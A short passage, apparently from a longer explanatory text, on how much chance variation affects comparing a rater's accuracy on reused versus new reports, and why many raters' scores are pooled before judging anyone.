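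The comparison needs many verdicts. A rater who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of report, and judges ten of each, will score at least 20 percentage points higher on the reused ones about one time in five by luck. An employer should therefore combine many raters' scores before concluding that they recognise the gold, and shouldn't dismiss anyone over a gap measured on ten reports of each kind.
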